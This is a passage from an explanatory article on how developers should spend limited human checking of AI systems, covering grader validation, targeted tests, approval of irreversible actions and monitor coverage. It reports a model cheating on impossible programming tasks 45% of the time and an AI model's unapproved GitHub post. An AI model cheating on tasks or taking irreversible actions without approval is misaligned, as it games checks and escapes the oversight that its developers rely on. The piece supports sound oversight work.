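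The people who validate graders also have to judge the responses themselves. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't just using language models. Huxiu mentions reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data. If a contractor asks a chatbot whether a response is good, comparing the contractor's answer with an AI grader's tests only whether two models agree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems may make correlated mistakes because they share training data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer who can afford only a few human judgements should spend part of the budget checking that people actually made them.

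### Where human checks are worth most

The value of a check depends on both how often a failure happens and how much harm it would do. Suppose one failure occurs in 1 task in 100 and costs the user $1, while another occurs in 1 task in 100,000 and costs $1 million. On average, the first costs a cent per task and the second costs $10. Yet checking 300 random tasks would probably find the first failure and have only a 0.3% chance of finding the second.

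Random sampling is therefore the wrong way to look for severe failures. Developers can instead construct situations in which such failures are likely. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time. Ten trials would almost certainly reveal a failure that common. Users seldom set impossible tasks, so the test doesn't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use, but it does help the developer find what to fix. Bowkis and colleagues also note that nobody can safely put a model in a position to cause serious harm to test it, so even targeted tests have to use simulations or milder situations.

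People can also approve actions that can't be undone. If an agent takes a million actions and 1,000 of them are irreversible, a person can review all 1,000, while a random sample of 1,000 actions would include only one irreversible action on average. The OpenAI model's post on GitHub is one example of an action that needed approval. Approval only works if the system can reliably identify irreversible actions, and a person who has to approve too many of them may stop reading carefully.

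Human judgement can also be useful before the work begins. Zhou, Xi and colleagues broke vague requests for websites into a series of small questions, mostly multiple choice, that a non-expert could answer. Specifications that GPT-5 wrote after asking these questions met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 48% for those the coding tool Codex wrote without asking any. Another model simulated the users in the main experiment, so real users might benefit less. Still, answering a few questions takes less time and expertise than inspecting a finished program, and it can prevent mistakes that are hard to reverse.

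Settings far from the training data also deserve extra human attention, as Claude 4's failures with tools showed. The policy and the AI grader can fail together there while the scores still look fine. A change of topic probably matters less than a change in what the model can do, how long it works or who can see the result, so a developer with limited money should check the first long agentic runs before checking more chats about a new subject.

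Some checks should come from real use because developers can't anticipate every problem. At OpenAI, supervised use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. A random sample is best for estimating how often things go wrong, since the cases people report aren't random. Reports from users and monitors are better for finding unusual cases, so both are needed.

Developers' practice in 2026 partly fits these priorities. Anthropic's automated assessments and OpenAI's whole-task monitor are cheap enough to run that they can cover far more than people could. But replaying known incidents, as OpenAI did, shows only how well a monitor catches familiar problems. To estimate what it misses, people would also have to read a random sample of the runs it did not flag.

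Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra, can catch problems that a developer misses because of its own assumptions. They add much less if they reuse the developer's scenarios and AI grader, because they will then tend to miss the same failures.
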